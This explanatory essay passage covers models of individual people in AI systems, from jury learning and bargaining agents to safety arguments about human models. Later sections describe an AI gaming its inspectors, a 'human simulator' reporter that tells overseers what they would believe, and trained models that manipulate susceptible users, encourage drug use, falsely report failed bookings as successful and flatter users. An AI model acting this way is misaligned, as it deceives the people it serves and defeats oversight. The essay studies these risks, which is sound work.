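The choice of voters matters as much as the voting rule. In jury learning, which Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a model predicts how each individual rater would judge an online comment. A moderator then specifies the makeup of a jury, such as twelve people, half of them from the group that a comment insults. The system draws many such juries from its modelled raters and reports a typical verdict. When people who work in moderation chose the juries, the verdict on 14% of comments changed. An ordinary classifier also reflects the judgments of a particular group, the people who happened to label its training data, but nobody had to choose that group openly.

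Voting also requires a list of options. Sara Fish and colleagues removed that requirement in 2023 with generative social choice, in which a language model writes statements and predicts how far each participant would agree with them. The aim is a short list in which every sizeable group finds a statement it supports. With 100 people and five statements, any 20 people who share a view should have a statement that reflects it. In a trial on how chatbots should adapt to their users, 93 of 100 participants felt mostly or perfectly represented by the list. As with the values interviews, this figure measures satisfaction, so a skilfully vague statement might score well.

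Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, suggested in 2023 that a model could imitate the discussion as well as the vote. Small representative groups would deliberate about questions of value, and a language model would learn from the records. For each new question, it would simulate a deliberation and report the conclusion. This is attractive because people can learn from each other in a discussion, whereas the models in the bread example only add up what each person already thought. But current digital twins overreact to experimental treatments, so a simulated assembly might be far too easy to persuade.

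### When voters disagree with themselves

Each of these systems needs examples of people's moral judgements, and researchers usually collect them once. In 2024, Kyle Boerstler and colleagues tested whether once is enough by asking people which of two patients should receive a kidney, and repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, people changed their answers about 10% to 18% of the time on average, depending on the study. They were less consistent on cases they found difficult or spent longer on.

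Changes of this size can decide a close vote. Suppose two of three people usually favour the first patient and one usually favours the second, and each has a 15% chance of voting the other way on any given day. A real vote would go to the second patient about 24% of the time. Models that always cast each person's usual vote would choose the first patient every time.

That might count in favour of the models, since a patient's chance of getting a kidney shouldn't depend on how well a voter slept. Whether it does depends on why the answers changed. If the changes are slips, modelling the usual answer removes them. If a participant reconsidered on the sixth day and came to a better view, a model of her usual answer gives more weight to her earlier judgements because there are more of them. And if she finds the two patients equally deserving in ways she can't compare, she may have no usual answer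 worth modelling. A record of her choices looks much the same in all three cases.

### Agents that bargain for their users

A person model could make deals instead of casting a vote. Krier develops this idea in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, building on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their conflict by private agreement if bargaining were quick and cheap. It usually isn't, so governments impose general rules. Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, thinks AI agents could make bargaining quick and cheap.

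In Krier's proposal, each person would have an agent with a detailed and changing model of what she wants. In his example, a family has a child with asthma. Their agent announces a high price for diesel lorries to use their street, and a delivery company's agent pays it or takes another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to get to hospital, the agents drop the price at once. For matters such as the character of a neighbourhood, Krier would give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

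If the model is wrong, the agent then offers the wrong price. Suppose Maria and another family both want the six o'clock carer. The early visit is worth £12 an evening to Maria and £9 to the other family, so her agent should be able to get it for about £10. If her agent infers from her requests for cheaper quotes that the visit is worth only £8 to her, it drops out, and her father eats at half past seven. If it overestimates the value at £20 and the other family's agent bluffs, Maria may pay more than the visit is worth to her.

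Even with a perfect estimate of a user's preferences, an agent would have to choose which ones to represent when they conflict. Krier imagines a health insurer offering a discount to customers who let their agents discourage sugary purchases. Maria, a customer who has resolved to give up cake, would accept at once but regret it when she was standing outside a bakery. Krier leaves open whether agents should correct such biases or "faithfully represent our psychological quirks".

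An agent that models someone accurately may also misreport her preferences. To stop homeowners from demanding absurd sums, Krier suggests that each privately enter the least she would accept from a developer, and that all of them then receive the same price. He argues that exaggerating can't raise anyone's payment, but it can if the common price is the highest amount entered. Suppose three owners would accept £10,000, £20,000 and £30,000, and the developer would pay up to £120,000 in total. If the third owner claims £38,000, the deal still goes through at £114,000, and she gets £8,000 more than if she had been honest. An agent that served her well would notice this opportunity. Other pricing rules might prevent such exaggeration, but they would have to withstand agents that are better than people at finding loopholes.

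Krier also acknowledges that the results depend on who starts with which rights, which he leaves to law and democratic politics. A poor farmer, for example, might sell the right to clean air cheaply because he needs the money. A commenter on the essay adds that the effort of dealing with someone can itself be informative. Now that AI can tailor a CV in seconds, a tailored CV no longer shows an employer that the applicant wants the job. Similarly, a letter that Maria wrote herself might move the care agency more than the thousandth message from an AI agent.

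Krier says the hardest part in practice is showing that an agent is aligned to its user. He cites research in which people expected a negotiating agent not only to get good terms but also to reflect their tactics, their ethical limits and the reputation they wanted. The memory tests of 2026 suggest that agents are some way from doing this, and those tests covered only advice and everyday tasks, with no opponent trying to exploit gaps in the agent's knowledge of its user.

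Krier expects competition to solve much of the problem, because people will abandon agents that serve them badly. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study by economists, describes users as weighing the quality of decisions against the effort they save, so some will knowingly accept a mediocre agent. Others won't know that their agent is mediocre. Maria can see what her agent paid for the half past seven visit, but she won't find out that the earlier one was available for £10 unless the agent tells her.

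## Why detailed knowledge of people can make an AI less safe

An agent that knows what Maria wants from a care agency also knows a lot about what she checks, what she skims and what she is willing to believe. In their 2019 essay *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant argue that this kind of knowledge makes an advanced AI more dangerous, and that researchers should put more effort into systems that work without it. Their argument covers models of people in general as well as of individuals. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, accepts much of their reasoning but rejects their conclusion.

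### Passing an inspection without being good

Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers first test it on made-up cities, and it returns sensible-looking plans with supporting arguments and figures. If the AI knows nothing about people, a plan looking good is fairly strong evidence that it is good. If the AI has a model of the engineers, it may have found a plan that suits them better than it suits the passengers.

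Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI could produce 1,000 designs, of which 100 are good. An inspector passes 90% of the good designs and mistakenly passes 10% of the bad ones. If the AI can predict what will impress the inspector, the share of bad designs that pass rises to 60%.

| | Good designs that pass | Bad designs that pass | Share of passing designs that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
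| One inspector, unknown to the AI | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| One inspector the AI can predict | 90 | 540 | 14% |
| Two inspectors, unknown to the AI | 81 | 9 | 90% |
| Two inspectors the AI can predict | 81 | 324 | 20% |

The last two rows assume that the inspectors make mistakes independently. Under that assumption, a second inspector helps a lot if the AI knows neither inspector, but not much if it can predict both.

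Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers instead of the subject. The student's marks go up but become a worse guide to what the student knows, as Goodhart's law suggests. Avoiding human models doesn't completely remove the problem. If the engineers reject a bad plan, repair the AI and try again, they may end up with a version whose mistakes they can't see. But they repeat this only a few times, whereas an AI with a model of the engineers can adjust every plan it considers.

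Shah replies that an AI without human models would be much less useful. He imagines all the ways an AI could behave and counts how much information it takes to pick out the behaviour people want. Each bit of information halves the possibilities, so twenty bits are enough to pick one out of a million. The most useful AI has the most information of this kind, which means it understands people very well.

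In the example, an AI that understood how people travel would presumably produce good designs more than 10% of the time. If 40% of its designs were good, half of those that passed a predictable inspector would be good, the same share as in the first row. So knowledge of people can make up for a weaker inspection, but here it has to quadruple the share of good designs to do so.

Maria's assistant needs to know about people to arrange her father's care. To check its work independently, she would need a source the assistant can't predict or influence, such as a neighbour who visits her father unannounced.

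### Bugs, manipulation and threats

Even a sound design can go wrong through a programming error. Kumar and Garrabrant give the example of a goal with the wrong sign, so that the AI minimises what it should maximise. With this error, an AI meant to solve puzzles will avoid solving them, but one meant to satisfy a detailed model of what Maria wants will look for whatever she dreads most. They conclude that human models make the very worst outcomes more likely, because an AI needs information about people to bring those outcomes about. This doesn't show that the average bug would do more harm in an AI with human models, since an AI that knows nothing about people could still cause a disaster by ignoring them.

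They also argue that modelling people is very close to manipulating them. If the assistant knows that Maria gives way when she is tired, it can protect her by saving difficult questions for the morning, or get its way by asking them at midnight. Garrabrant later came to think the strongest form of this worry is about what overseers can detect. If an AI is only supposed to think about physics, any reasoning about people is a warning sign. Maria's assistant is supposed to think about her constantly, so its overseers would have to distinguish plans to help her from plans to steer her, even though both draw on the same model of her.

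Shah agrees that manipulation is harder to detect in such a system, but he is more optimistic about oversight. He also points out that oversight teaches an AI about people. If trainers reward only results, such as whether a simulated bridge stands, their feedback can reveal very little about them. If they also judge how the AI reached its results, the AI learns what they consider good reasoning. A strict ban on human models would therefore rule out a kind of supervision that might catch dangerous thinking early. Garrabrant accepts that an AI trained without such supervision might reason in ways nobody understands. He thinks the two risks are of different kinds and that researchers should work on both.

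They agree more about tasks. Shah thinks an AI's purpose matters more than the source of its feedback, and would prefer developers to favour physics and engineering over sales and marketing. A personal assistant's work is closer to sales. He also doubts that ignorance of people would remain a protection as AI improves, because a vastly more capable science AI with goals of its own could learn about people quickly.

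An AI that knows what a person values can also be exploited by someone who threatens those things. Suppose a fraudster gets into the care agency's email account and threatens to cancel tonight's visit to Maria's father unless her assistant pays £500. An assistant that didn't know how much he matters to her might ignore the message. One that did might decide that paying is the lesser harm, and the fraudster might then repeat the demand. The assistant could follow a rule of never paying, but Maria herself might well pay, so it would have to act against its own model of her.

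Kumar and Garrabrant add that predicting people could produce goal-directed parts inside the AI, though they expect human models to increase this risk only slightly.

### How far language models have settled the question

Kumar and Garrabrant conceded in 2019 that it would be hard to keep AI from modelling people. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it, and a machine that could only prove theorems would not obviously improve people's lives. Among other things, they suggested training AI in virtual worlds, where it would be less likely to develop models of people than if it learned from human text and video.

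The leading developers have since done the opposite, training their language models on enormous amounts of human writing. Digital twins built on those models can predict many of a stranger's survey answers from one interview. Shah had argued that avoiding human models would help only if nobody first built AI that uses them, since that AI would be more useful. That would require either worldwide agreement or a single developer with a long lead, and neither exists today.

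Developers can still choose systems with little knowledge of people for some kinds of work. Shah gives the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Developers can also decide how much a language model learns about each user. Training on millions of books doesn't teach a model that a photograph of Maria's father smiling will stop her asking about his tablets, but two years of her messages could. The 2019 argument is therefore mostly too late for language models, but it still applies to the decision to add a detailed model of one person.

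### Reporting what a person would believe

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how an AI's model of a person could keep people from learning the truth. In its example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault by operating equipment too complicated for people to follow. The AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible plan, and people judge whether the predicted video looks good. One plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly, the AI must in some sense register the tampering, but people who see only the video will approve the plan.

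One remedy is to train a part of the AI, called the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can provide the right answers only in cases they understand, so the reporter trains on these easy cases. Two very different reporters would do equally well on them.

- The *direct translator* works out the answer from the AI's own picture of what happened and puts it in terms people use.
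- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from watching the video, and gives that as the answer.

Suppose Maria has a camera in her father's kitchen and asks the assistant each evening whether he has taken his tablets.

| What happened | What Maria would conclude from the video | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| He took them in full view | Taken | "Taken" | "Taken" |
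| They stayed on the table in full view | Not taken | "Not taken" | "Not taken" |
| The carer pocketed them with her back to the camera | Taken | "Not taken" | "Taken" |

If the training examples all resemble the first two rows, they don't favour the honest reporter over the human simulator. If Maria gets even one example wrong, training will favour the human simulator, because the simulator reproduces her mistake. More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently clever plan might fool them too, and Christiano and colleagues would rather not depend on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from the AI guarding it.

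*ELK prize results*, a follow-up from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses a proposed fix that rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the AI's internal state. A human simulator should earn less reward because it ignores that state, but it could use the state as a source of random numbers to pick any version of events that fits the video. If the video left a 2% chance that Maria's father had missed his tablets, this reporter would say "not taken" on a random 2% of evenings, regardless of whether he had taken them.

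These are examples of what could go wrong, and it isn't obvious which kind of reporter would result from training. But a detailed model of Maria probably makes the bad outcome more likely, because an assistant that can already predict what she would believe has most of what it needs to be a human simulator. She would also have trouble noticing the false answers, since they would be the ones she expected.

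### How much personal data adds to persuasion

One way to test whether detailed knowledge helps an AI to manipulate people is to measure whether personal data makes it more persuasive. The largest study found only a small effect. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had language models argue about politics with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. A model told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by about 8 percentage points. Personal data added 0.43 points on average, and less than 1 point however the researchers used it. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence added 2.3 points. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate.

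An experiment that Salvi and colleagues published in the same year seems to contradict this. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) reports that GPT-4 had a success rate of 64.4% when it had personal information, and that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher than with a human persuader who had none. But that comparison changes both the persuader and the personal information, so it can't show how much the information contributed.

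The studies of 2026 disagree. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked people to rank three comparable shares, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. When the AI tailored its arguments to each person's circumstances and values, the proportion who changed their ranking rose from 35% to 59%. Matching the person's conversational style had no reliable effect. People noticed that the tailored arguments had influenced them more, but they didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. A company that monitored only users' ratings of the AI would have missed the change in their decisions.

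*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) tested an assistant that argued against a budget experts had recommended for a fictional city's flood defences. The assistant was most persuasive when it was neutral in tone and used no personal information. Explaining the issue through a person's job or hobbies made it less persuasive unless it was also warm, and even then it did no better than the neutral version without personal information. In every version, most of the people who had first approved the budget rejected it after the conversation.

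The difference may come from what the tailoring was about. An analogy from someone's hobby doesn't address what she cares about in the decision, whereas an argument based on her financial circumstances might. This can't be the full explanation, because Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models people's own reasons for their views and still found little effect. The accuracy of the tailoring matters too. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) reports that personalised appeals raised donations in one study but not in another, while appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones in both.

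None of these systems had as much information about anyone as Maria's assistant would have after two years, and none tested its arguments on an accurate simulation of the person. Hackenburg and colleagues came closest with a method in which a trained model used personal data to select the most persuasive reply, but this also added less than a point. So a few facts about Maria's age and politics would probably give an AI little extra power over her. Nobody has measured how much more persuasive a detailed model of a person would make an AI, and present AI systems can be quite persuasive without one.

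### Flattery and the most susceptible users

Averages can also hide harm to a minority. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models to earn approval from simulated users. Some models learned to encourage drug use or violence in users who responded well to encouragement, and others claimed that failed bookings had succeeded. When only 2% of users were susceptible, a model acting as a therapist learned to recognise them and misbehaved only with them.

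Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the models' scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better, but it sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often failed to distinguish the manipulative models from the originals.

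The users were themselves language models, and the susceptible ones came with descriptions hinting that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. Real people don't come with such descriptions, but a detailed model of a person could provide similar hints. The manipulation resulted from rewarding approval, without the developers asking for it.

Personal data can also make an AI more agreeable without any further training. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models for inappropriate agreement, which means going along with a claim the model should correct or qualify. This is a stricter definition of flattery than most because it excludes accurate agreement. Placing a profile of the user just before the question raised the rate by 7 percentage points across the models. Earlier conversation with a different user also raised it,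 but a long impersonal text lowered it slightly. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from any personal talk, even when it isn't about the user.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that the people who compare replies during training have only a weak preference for being agreed with, and that it is often strongest where agreeing is right. This preference is a common explanation for flattery. Because it is weak, better training data might not be enough to stop an assistant from flattering a user it knows well.

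*Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with a memory system were more sycophantic than models that reread the old conversations, and that much of the increase came from the step that extracts notes. One remedy it proposes is to include the assistant's side of the conversation in the memory. Notes that record only what the user said leave out any time the assistant disagreed.

*PersistBench* (2026) describes three kinds of stored information that models tend to echo: strong beliefs, preferences tied to the user's identity, and claims of expertise. Suppose the assistant's notes record Maria's belief that her father falls because of his slippers. When she asks why he has fallen again, the assistant may talk about slippers and leave out his new blood-pressure tablets, a worse answer than she would get from a system with no record of her belief.

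### Privacy

A person model combines information that Maria's bank, her doctor and her brother used to hold separately. Products are already starting to combine information in this way. According to Rahman and colleagues, ChatGPT began letting users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories" in June 2026.

An accurate model of Maria would give a thief more than her bank statements, which show what she has spent. The thief could use the model to work out which story about her father would get her to send money. The care agency could use it to predict how far it could raise the fee before she left. The model might also reveal something she has never told anyone, such as an illness inferred from her sleep and spending. If the inference is wrong, she may never get the chance to correct it.

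Much of the information about Maria is also about other people. To predict what she will do, the model needs to represent her father's health, her brother's temper and the carers' habits, and none of these people agreed to this. The information may also be difficult to delete later. Maria can delete a line from a written memory, but if developers have fine-tuned a model on her messages, what it learned isn't stored in a single line that she could delete.

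People may not notice how much they reveal to a chatbot. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about their relationships on five days. Personalisation made no significant difference to how close they felt to it. But when the chatbot remembered earlier conversations, the number of personal details in their messages grew faster from day to day. People's own ratings of how much they had disclosed didn't show this difference, and they didn't report significantly more regret or find the chatbot creepier. The extra disclosure was small and came from an exploratory analysis, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds up, asking users whether they feel comfortable won't show how much they have revealed.

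Keeping the model on Maria's own device would protect her from some of these dangers, but not from someone who gets hold of the device. It would also mean using a smaller language model.

### When a simulated person might have moral claims

Kumar and Garrabrant's last argument is that the simulations themselves could be mistreated. Some computations may produce beings that feel pain or pleasure, and a model of a person seems more likely than most programs to share whatever makes people matter morally. Bostrom calls the mistreatment of such beings "mind crime".

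How far this applies to person models depends on what makes people matter. If people matter because they can feel, and feeling requires a living body, then no software copy of Maria has any moral claims. If feeling requires only the right internal processes, an emulation that reproduced the workings of her brain would probably have the same claims as she does. A preference model that turns a letter into a score almost certainly has none on either view. Someone who thinks having projects of one's own is enough to matter might also give some weight to a simulation that pursued its own aims from day to day, even if it felt nothing.

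Digital twins are harder to classify because developers judge them by their answers, and their internal workings may be nothing like Maria's. But if Wyeth is right that predicting a person in more and more situations eventually leads to an emulation, the moral risk grows as the model becomes more useful.

Asking the simulation wouldn't show whether it has feelings. A faithful twin of Maria would say that it has feelings and doesn't want to be deleted, because that is what Maria would say. If developers trained it to deny having feelings, the denial would be equally poor evidence.

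If a simulation of a person does have moral claims, they would limit how an assistant could use it. Suppose the assistant puts 200 questions a day to an emulation of Maria, starting a fresh copy for each question and erasing it afterwards. If each copy thinks for what feels like ten minutes, the copies together live through about 33 hours a day. Maria could agree to this on her own behalf, but the copies would be the ones spending those hours on questions such as whether to break a promise to her father.
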